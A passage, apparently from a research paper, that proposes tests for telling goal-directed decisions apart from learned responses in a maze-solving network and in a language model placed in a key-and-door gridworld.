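The two methods would differ more on what happens inside the network. Suppose a probe can read from the network's memory which side it expects the cheese to be on. A factored set can include both this expectation and the choice. Suppose also that when the ice makes the choice irrelevant, the expectation still varies with the cheese but the choice does not. The test will then count only the choice as a decision. Algorithm 1 would also need a way to set the expectation from outside. Arghal and colleagues' failed interventions suggest that this may be difficult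 even when a probe can read the variable.

If the small test succeeded, a language model could replace the network in Arghal and colleagues' grids. The key and the door would always look the same, but in some conversations the key would open the door and in others it would jam a door that was already unlocked. The model would learn which over several attempts in the same conversation. A model that picks up keys to reach the goal should learn to leave alone the keys that jam the door. To complete the terminal-edge test, some conversations would put the model on the goal square after a fixed number of steps, whatever it did. If it still picked up keys that open doors and avoided keys that jam them, its behavior would be a learned response to keys, with no sign that it was trying to reach the goal.
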